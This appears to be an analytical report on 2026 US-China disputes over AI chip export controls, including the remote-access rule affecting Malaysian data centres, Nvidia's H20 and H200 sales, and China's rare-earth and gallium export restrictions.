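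Courts may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, so the issue is more likely to come up when a company defends itself against a penalty. Few operators will want to take that risk. A data centre in Johor might win its case after several years, but be unable to buy chips in the meantime because no supplier will sell to it.

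### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he left after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years.

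American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of those chips to China, which the company denies. According to a partial chronology from the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites alongside Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, but the departments' statement refers only to conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore has separately confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

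On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of their involvement in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. Malaysia says only two of the three entities listed under its name are Malaysian, and it is still checking Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix.

Diverting chips to China and renting them to Chinese companies are separate matters, although the scandal has blurred the distinction. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, it broke rules that had existed since 2022. Renting chips in Johor to Chinese companies was an open business that most lawyers thought legal. The scandal still explains much of the new rule's timing. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Huang, according to the US government broadcaster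 Voice of America.

The scandal also exposed a quarrel inside the administration. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained on television that several departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months and that the Commerce Department controlled the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Trump said there were "two different views", one friendlier to China, and that he understood both. The Commerce Department's reluctance affects how seriously to take the rule, because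 that department will grant or refuse the licences.

### Malaysia's answer

On 12 November, before the rule appeared and while Megaspeed was in the news, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to declare their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. Johari later limited the chip declarations to models that American export controls cover.

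After 16 November, ministers promised to comply with the US restrictions and asked Washington to clarify them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Johari wanted details on licensing and on services to third parties, and that he would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had replied. The government told operators not to house or serve the seven blacklisted entities. "We will comply," the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg in an interview that The Straits Times published as *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

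Compliance will be harder than that suggests, because the ministry doesn't know who the customers are. Johari admitted he had no details of operators' Chinese clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said that nobody had required operators to report such information before and that most had signed confidentiality agreements, according to an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, republished by The Straits Times. Firms that supply only the building, power and cooling may not know who ends up using the machines inside. The government's data-centre bill isn't due in parliament until 2027, probably after the American deadline. In practice, chip suppliers will do most of the enforcing, since they can't safely ship to an operator that doesn't answer their questions.

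On 1 December Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had said the same to Trump in Manila.

He described the American condition as a requirement that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States, but the November rule contains no such requirement. He may have been describing a demand from the separate trade talks, or he may have confused the two. Either way, his refusal doesn't conflict with the remote-access rule, which restricts American chips and leaves Chinese investors free to build factories. Malaysia gave up little by refusing, and the refusal reassured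 the investors behind RM38 billion of its new projects.

### What a host can bargain with

A company that has built a data centre in Johor and paid for a grid connection can't move them and has a lot to lose if the Malaysian government turns hostile, so each new project should give Malaysia some leverage. Anwar made a related argument in December, when he spoke of using "the role of American companies themselves" in the talks and mentioned Nvidia and a $15 billion Google project. American firms also package and test chips in Malaysia, which does about 13% of that work worldwide, and moving their operations would take years.

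The exemption for American buyers undercuts this. Amir said that the largest cloud operators in Malaysia were "generally western-dominated" and used their computers mainly for themselves. Google and Microsoft can keep importing chips by filing monthly paperwork, so they have little reason to use their influence in Washington on Malaysia's behalf. The companies that need help are Malaysian ones and those with Chinese customers, and American politicians have less reason to listen to them. Malaysia could try to enlist the big operators by making it harder for them to do business, but that would deter the new investors the government wants.

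Acting with its neighbours might work better for Malaysia, but the rule discourages it. According to Katten, officials will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS when they review licences for the five countries, which gives Malaysia and Thailand a reason to compete over who cooperates more. It helps Malaysia that ordinary business can't avoid the licence by moving to Singapore or Indonesia, but it could move to Japan or India, where companies need a licence only if they serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

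Washington's weak point in the region is that it gives governments little assurance that concessions will be rewarded. In 2025 Malaysia withdrew the Huawei announcement, introduced permits and signed a promise to follow American controls, yet in November 2026 it was still on the list of risky countries. American officials could answer that these concessions covered chips leaving the country, while the real trade was in renting out computing power. The ministry does not know who the customers are, which supports that argument. But BIS did not publish what a country must do to get off the list, whereas the Diffusion Rule had set out how a country could get a larger chip allocation.

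Some penalties for governments are more credible than others. Restrictions on Malaysian exports would hurt the American firms that make electronics there, so Washington would hesitate to impose them. Washington loses almost nothing by blacklisting a few companies, and it took that step eight days after announcing the rule. Malaysia told its operators to cut off those companies almost immediately.

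CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in the worst case the curbs would disrupt data centres for six months, delay a quarter of construction under way and take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. That is about RM4 billion, or $1 billion, in an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The figure is small partly because a data centre's most expensive contents are imports, which add nothing to national output, and because the buildings employ few people once they are finished.

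The outcome could be worse than CIMB's scenario. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen", and that some operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, thinks that projects without a clear way to satisfy American rules will struggle to raise money. Neither man offered data, and both were describing capacity that hasn't been built, so their remarks are consistent with a modest loss of growth in 2027 and a much smaller industry in 2030. American import restrictions, which CIMB's scenario leaves out, would do more damage than either.

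### What the rule costs the United States

Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire, according to The Tech Portal. Huang told investors in August 2025 that Nvidia earned about $35 billion from each gigawatt of AI data centre. If the rule cancelled a full gigawatt of Southeast Asian capacity meant for Chinese customers, Nvidia would lose at most that amount, spread over the years of construction. Its sales in the year to January 2026 were $216 billion. While demand exceeds supply, it would lose much less, because other customers would buy the chips. Nvidia would face a real loss if the shortage ended, or if Chinese developers who could no longer rent its chips wrote their software for Huawei's and didn't come back.

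The rule also hurts American cloud companies by limiting what they can rent abroad to ByteDance, which Patel described as one of the biggest customers at both Oracle and Google. Chinese companies expected the rule and tried to reserve capacity in overseas data centres in the days before it appeared. The low threshold and the 90-day limit on existing services make this stockpiling less useful than it was for buyers of ASML's machines.

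The day after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's dealings with other countries. He said the measures violated understandings between the two governments and that China would take "necessary measures", without naming any. Trump was then on his way to Asia, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping that Thursday.

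Chinese companies have a legal alternative that doesn't depend on Malaysia, which is to rent chips in the United States. The National Law Review points out that the new rule doesn't restrict this, because chips in an American data centre have never been exported. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Johor in February could ask to rent the same hardware in Virginia. If American companies accept such customers, some of Malaysia's lost business will move to the United States and Chinese developers will keep their access to the chips.

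## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chips offered to China and largely refused

While Chinese companies were renting Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, the Trump administration was offering to let them buy weaker ones in China, first the H20 and later the far more powerful H200. The companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government discouraged them from buying the H20 and let in only small numbers of the H200. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026.

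### The H20 and the magnets

The H20's TPP of about 2,400 is half the licensing threshold, but its fast memory makes it good at inference, or running a trained AI model. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell.

In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Officials soon explained in public what Becher calls a quiet reversal. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration had included the H20 in a trade deal to obtain rare-earth magnets, whose export China had been restricting since April. Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the ban as a negotiating chip the Americans had used in earlier talks. China thus regained access to a chip it had been free to buy in March. It is hard to tell how much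 the H20 helped to free the magnets, because Washington lifted curbs on chip-design software and ethane at about the same time.

In August 2025 Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its H20 revenue from China and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. By then the Chinese government was turning against the H20. Lutnick had said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October, so Washington's 15% would have been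 about $7.5 million.

### A better chip, with conditions

On 8 December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα*. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory. Its TPP is more than three times the licensing threshold, and Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes it as roughly six times more powerful than the H20. Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of the deal. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had come to think selling an older generation could slow China's drive for independence without giving up America's lead.

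The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips on its merits, instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express lists the main conditions:

- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
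- Chinese buyers must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The importer pays a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for that purpose.

Routing the H200 through the United States probably serves a legal purpose as well. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export-control law forbids charging for licences, so the 15% arrangement for the H20 was legally doubtful. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so if the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, the US government can collect its share as a tax on imports.

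### Two permissions for every chip

The Chinese government responded with an approval system of its own. In December 2025 its planning and industry ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and for what. One proposal would have made companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, but customers later told it they could not go through with their orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

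By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any. After a summit in Beijing that month, Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The first deliveries came in the summer. Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

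China's rules became clearer after that. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays a July report that officials would allow limited purchases for training models but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. A Chinese buyer therefore needed an American licence to acquire the chips and a Chinese licence to bring them into the mainland.

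| Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to Chinese-linked companies, by May 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Commerce Department approved, by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s that China might approve in total, as reported in July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| H200s that each of several large Chinese companies had obtained by November 2026 | about 10,000 |

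The first two figures come from a House committee's report, which WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* summarises. The Hong Kong figure is less certain, because it rests on two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That total covers all its licensed Hopper data-centre products, including the H200, and Nvidia gave no breakdown. Even at $20,000 a chip, which is well below street prices, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet booked most of it as sold.

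On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A spokesperson later said shipments had stopped despite earlier approvals, so Washington had probably not withdrawn the licences. Chinese import limits and the political scandal then surrounding Nvidia are both plausible explanations. The halt cost Nvidia little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue that quarter.

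Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. On the unofficial market, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier.

### Nvidia's case against a ban

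Nvidia's interests match neither government's. It would like to sell China its best products, whereas Washington wants to hold those back and Beijing wants to replace them. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13% of its revenue. Huang lobbied for months before the January rule. Trump picked him up in Alaska on the way to the Beijing summit in May, and in September Huang sat at the head table when Xi dined at the White House. His access helped him win over Trump, but Chinese officials were restricting imports to depend less on companies like Nvidia.

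Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei the Chinese market. Chinese customers buy Huawei's chips instead, Huawei uses the income to develop better ones, and programmers learn to write for its hardware rather than Nvidia's. The market has moved that way. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. Huang has put Nvidia's share at effectively zero, so he must be using a narrower measure.

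These figures don't show that American controls caused the decline. The foreign share was still falling in 2026, when Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was blocking them. China had also made replacing foreign chips a national goal well before 2022. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Reporter.gr, expects China to keep reducing its dependence whether or not it can buy American chips. Huang's defenders can reply that the controls made the goal urgent. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by The Korea Times, thinks the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing and that China has since made real progress in building its own supply chain.

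Huawei's limited output is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. Kessler's estimate of at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 may have been too low, and production has probably grown since, but shortages persisted. Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks* reported in May 2026 that Chinese factories were struggling to increase output and that a lack of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration usage. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, advertises its use of domestic chips, but press reports in 2025 said it had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's hardware and had gone back to Nvidia's.

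If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a ban on the H200 can't give it many more sales, and an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of displacing a Huawei chip. Huang's argument about software is stronger. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a widely used open-source program for running models now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei chips. Once developers have done that work, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Huawei's hardware remains inferior. The article also quotes analysts who expect Nvidia's halt to speed up the move to domestic chips, though a state newspaper has an interest in reporting that view.

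### Huang's resignation and return

The Megaspeed scandal led Huang to resign on 12 November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* describes him as the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls and says Beijing had been bracing for tougher controls since his resignation.

Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Trump publicly urged the board to reinstate him on 20 November, and it did so three days later, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls and a chief compliance officer post (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'*, 2026).

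Huang's return gave supporters of chip sales back their best-known advocate, but in a weaker position. In the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, accused Nvidia of jeopardising national security, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said that Huang had lied to justify selling to China (opening statements in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He also said he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*). He said that the government sets policy and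 Nvidia must "comply fully" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). It would be awkward for him to campaign for looser controls soon after this testimony.

Huang also now owes his job partly to the president, although he testified that he did not think Trump expected anything in return. Chinese officials saw Trump rescue the main advocate of chip sales a week after his administration tightened the rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that American agencies have "different practices" and that China would be patient while Washington decided what it wanted, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

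### What the offer was worth to Beijing

The bargaining formula helps to explain why an offer that Chinese companies welcomed gained Washington so little. Take the earlier example, in which A and B can share a gain of 100 and have 20 and 10 without a deal. Let A be the United States and B the Chinese government. Without any further costs A gets 55. Now suppose that B attaches a cost L to buying American chips, because the purchases delay China's own industry. The gain to be shared is then 100 − L, and A's share becomes

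(100 − L + 20 − 10)/2 = 55 − L/2

If L is 40, A gets 35. If L is more than 70, less than 30 remains to share. The two sides already have 30 between them without a deal, so no price would suit both. A Chinese technology company would buy because it doesn't bear L. The government bears L, or thinks it does, and it can block imports.

L is not the same for all chips, however, because it depends on what they replace. Chinese processors can already handle many inference tasks, so an H200 used for inference takes a sale from Huawei or Cambricon. Training is harder to do on Chinese chips, so an H200 used for training is more useful and displaces fewer domestic sales. Beijing's reported policy of allowing some H200s for training and steering inference towards domestic chips fits this difference, since it let China accept the most useful part of the offer and refuse the rest.

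China could also refuse more easily because its companies had other ways to use Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). These sources made China better off without a deal. The remote-access rule of 16 November threatened access to rented data centres, which should have made H200s at home more attractive, but Kress announced the halt the next day.

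Beijing had reason to doubt that supplies would last. Within 19 months, Chinese buyers had seen Washington ban the H20, restore it and then approve the H200, and had seen Nvidia stop shipping that chip too. In the H20 episode, the United States had lost the reputation for steadiness it needed to make a promise of chips credible. Such doubt lowers the value of an offer. Suppose, for illustration, that steady access to the H200 is worth 60 units to China, and that losing it after companies have built their systems around it does 40 units of harm. If Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that sales will continue, the offer is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40. If they think the chance is 40%, it is worth nothing.

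### Whether the controls are still for sale

By tying the H20 to magnets, Lutnick and Bessent also told China that it could get an export control relaxed by offering something in return. This affects later talks even if nobody mentions chips. If Chinese officials expect holding out to bring another relaxation, and so value a deadlock at 30 instead of 10, the American share falls from 55 to 45 with L at zero. They also learn that restricting minerals can loosen chip controls, which gives them a reason to do it again.

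American officials have since tried to dispel that expectation. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Greer, the trade representative, said that the United States had taken national security export controls "off the table". On 12 November he told CNBC that export controls were important to the United States, which 24/7 Wall St. interpreted as a refusal to relax them (*USTR Greer signals no softening on export controls for chips*, 2026). Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy and that he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

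Other remarks weakened the message. Greer had called the controls "fluid" in May and said that officials weighed overseas sales against security. A week before Bessent named the H200 as the ceiling, he had complained that Trump wanted China to receive nothing "above H100s" (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). The two chips share a processor, so he may have meant the same thing, but officials should describe a firm limit consistently. Most damagingly, when a reporter asked Trump on 20 November whether he was considering easing the chip bans, he answered that he was discussing "a very comprehensive deal with China". AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026) reports that he then said he wanted only older chips to go and did not mind "if none go". That indifference leaves the H200 with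 little value as a bargaining chip.

Greer's phrase "off the table" is also ambiguous. Chinese officials could take it as a promise that Washington would not loosen the controls in a trade deal, or that it would not change them at all. China's leaders regard new controls as a breach of the trade truce, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by The Korea Times. China's foreign ministry made the same argument against the remote-access rule in November.

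The best evidence that Washington is holding firm is that it has not licensed Blackwell or Rubin chips for direct sale to China, and the defence bill before Congress would write the Blackwell ban into law. After the Huang scandal, an official who relaxed the controls would face an angry Congress, so backing down would do the administration more political damage than it did in 2025. Beijing is also pressing less hard for an end to the controls. At talks on AI safety in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to ending them, according to former Biden officials, while Greer says that they did not raise the subject in the AI talks of September 2026. China may have concluded that Washington would not trade away the controls, but its refusal of the H200 fits better with Chan's explanation that it has become more confident of doing without American chips.

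### Dependence and advantage

Supporters of the sales think China is less dangerous if it relies on American chips. Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Beijing's behaviour lends this some support, because it probably would not have rationed H200s, or considered tying them to purchases of Chinese chips, unless it feared that imports would hold back its own industry. But the rationing also stopped the policy from working. The $35 billion order for graphics cards suggests Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, although those cards were legal without Trump's December concession.

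Critics think Washington sold an advantage it could not easily recover. Doshi, the former Biden adviser, argued that computing power was America's main advantage, since China already led in electricity and engineers. The Institute for Progress estimated that H200 exports would cut the American lead in AI computing power in 2026 from about ten times China's to at most five times. Its technology director, Tim Fist, expected Chinese cloud companies to combine Nvidia chips with Chinese models and compete with American firms abroad. The House committee's report objected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, together received approval for 272,000 chips, nearly a third of the total.

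China took so few of the chips that most of the harm the critics predicted did not happen in 2026. The administration can claim little credit for that, because it had approved more than four times as many chips as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year and let Beijing decide how many would arrive.

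## China's minerals and the Nexperia dispute: supply threats against third countries

In the H200 dispute Beijing used its power to refuse imports. It can also withhold exports, especially of refined metals that chipmakers elsewhere can't quickly replace. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of these metals to put pressure on the United States and Japan, and in October 2025 it restricted exports of finished chips to put pressure on the Netherlands.

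### What the minerals do, and how the licences work

Gallium is used in radio chips and in efficient power converters for servers. Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals* cites American government figures that integrated circuits account for 73% of US gallium use, and an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that AI data centres may need up to a tenth of today's world gallium supply by 2030. Chipmakers add germanium to silicon to make transistors faster, and antimony to change how silicon conducts. Yttrium, one of the 17 rare earth metals, coats the inside of etching machines to protect the walls from plasma. Other rare earths go into the magnets that position wafers in lithography machines, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps such magnets working when they are hot.

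China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. The Chinese exporter applies to the commerce ministry and names the foreign buyer and the final use. According to Adamas Intelligence's *China-US deal*, a decision on the similar licences for rare earths can take 45 working days or more. Officials can therefore put pressure on a country by delaying decisions without announcing anything, and the country will struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

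In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of all three metals to the United States. It also barred firms in other countries from passing Chinese supplies on to American buyers, but American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months.

China imposed the April 2025 controls two days after Trump announced his tariffs. They require licences for exports of seven rare earths, and of magnets containing them, to any country. In May China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets, 77% less than in March, and some American and European carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants. In June American and Chinese officials agreed in London to resume the exports, in talks that also restored sales of the H20 chip. By then Chinese officials had received hundreds of licence applications, according to *Trump Strikes a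 Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### The package of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. According to MetroToday's *Nvidia, la sfida sulle terre rare entra nel confronto Usa-Cina* (2026), they cover five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), rare-earth processing equipment and technology, some lithium batteries and graphite materials, and goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths.

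A new rule would have required a Chinese licence for any foreign product in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1%, according to Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026). A German firm selling a motor to South Korea, for example, might have had to ask Beijing first. Officials would have judged applications case by case for goods used to make processors at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers, which covers the leading factories of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

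China had copied the idea of the American foreign direct product rule and could have enforced its version similarly, by cutting off the next shipment of metal to a magnet maker that disobeyed. Tracing a 0.1% share through several layers of suppliers would have been much harder, and many manufacturers don't know where the metal in their components came from. But a firm that doesn't know has to assume that it needs a licence, so the rule could have done a lot of damage even if poorly enforced. The IEA warned in July 2026 that the full package could put about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk (Kern 2026, *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*).

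### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. The United States shelved its "50 percent rule", published a month earlier, which would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Trump also cut tariffs on Chinese goods, to 47% by his count. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China put off the October package and promised to buy American soybeans, and both sides paused higher port fees on each other's ships. In November China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

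| Chinese measure | Covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing since 2023–24 | gallium, germanium and antimony, to all countries | in force |
| Ban of December 2024 | the same metals, to the United States | on hold into January 2027 |
| Licensing since April 2025 | seven rare earths and their magnets, to all countries | in force |
| Package of October 2025 | five more rare earths, equipment, batteries, graphite, foreign-made goods | on hold until 10 January 2027 |
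| Ban of January 2026 | dual-use goods for military purposes, to Japan | in force |

China gave up little at Busan, because most of the October package had not yet taken effect and the April licensing stayed. The White House claimed that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls. The American summary of the two presidents' May 2026 meeting in Beijing omitted that phrase and said only that China would address concerns about shortages, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026). Beijing had made its first set of controls look normal by adding a second, harsher set and then withdrawing it, much as Washington had done with the H20.

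### Extending the truce by weeks

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to extend the truce, but more than a month later neither had published a formal notice, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China's Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn't As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*. On 9 November, a day before the old suspension ran out, China's commerce ministry renewed it for two months, until 10 January 2027. On 24 November it also extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Reports differ on when that pause now ends. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) gives 27 January, while Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report, says the extension aligned the pause with the measures expiring on 10 January.

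A short suspension lets China threaten the United States without announcing a new restriction, because the old one returns if officials do nothing. By January, Trump and Xi will have met at the G20 summit in Florida, Congress will probably have settled what the defence bill says about chips and chipmaking tools, and Greer expects to have finished an investigation that could bring new tariffs on Chinese goods. Beijing can see these results before it decides whether to renew the suspension. Kern calls the November extension "a cheap gift", since the measures had already been on hold for a year.

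The method has two weaknesses. First, Beijing has never said which American action would end the pause. The remote-access rule came out on 16 November, but China still renewed the gallium suspension eight days later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and had kept "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. American officials could just as easily conclude that China will tolerate the next chip rule too. Second, short extensions give buyers little assurance. A buyer who expects the same threat every two months gains little by conceding and has good reason to find another supplier.

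### Where the rare earths went

Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS compared China's exports in the ten months before and after Busan. *Chips und Seltene Erden*, an article on the German site aktiencheck.de, gives their totals, and the bottom row is calculated from those totals by subtraction.

| Destination | Ten months before Busan | Ten months after |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1,631 tonnes | 1,590 tonnes |
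| United States and Japan | 1,188 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Everyone else | 443 tonnes | 1,090 tonnes |

The share going to the United States and Japan fell from 73% to 31%, while the total hardly changed. Slow licensing alone should have hurt all buyers, so most of the shift is probably deliberate.

The steady total does not show that supply has returned to normal. China exported 48,097 tonnes of all rare-earth ores, metals and compounds between January and October 2026, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026), so the CSIS figures must cover a small subset, presumably the controlled elements. Most of the months before Busan also came after the April controls, so the total is steady only against a period when exports were already low. Canadian Mining Journal's *China's rare earth grip persists despite Trump-Xi summit, BMI says*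 (2026) put exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium at 41% to 49% of their level in the year before the controls.

The German article adds that monthly American imports fell by 75%, from 76.8 to 19.3 tonnes, and exports to Japan by 68%. These figures can't have the same baseline as the table, because the combined fall would then be between 68% and 75%, and the table shows 58%. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), which summarises the same analysis, measures the American fall from "pre-restriction levels", so the 75% figure probably compares 2026 with the months before April 2025.

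Redirecting rare-earth exports costs China very little, which makes a threat to do it again credible. China found other buyers for the rare earths that the United States and Japan didn't get, and it earned more. According to The Tribune, the value of its rare-earth exports rose 46% in the first ten months of 2026 while the volume fell 9%. These exports, excluding magnets, brought in $584 million, compared with $341 billion for integrated circuits.

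Some of the "everyone else" tonnage may have reached American and Japanese firms indirectly, inside components made in Europe or South Korea. Jessica DiCarlo, a geographer on the Trivium podcast, doubts that Beijing can simply turn exports on and off, because provinces, local officials and companies all influence what leaves the country. That is a good reason to distrust any single month's figures, but it doesn't easily explain why the two countries in dispute with China lost the most.

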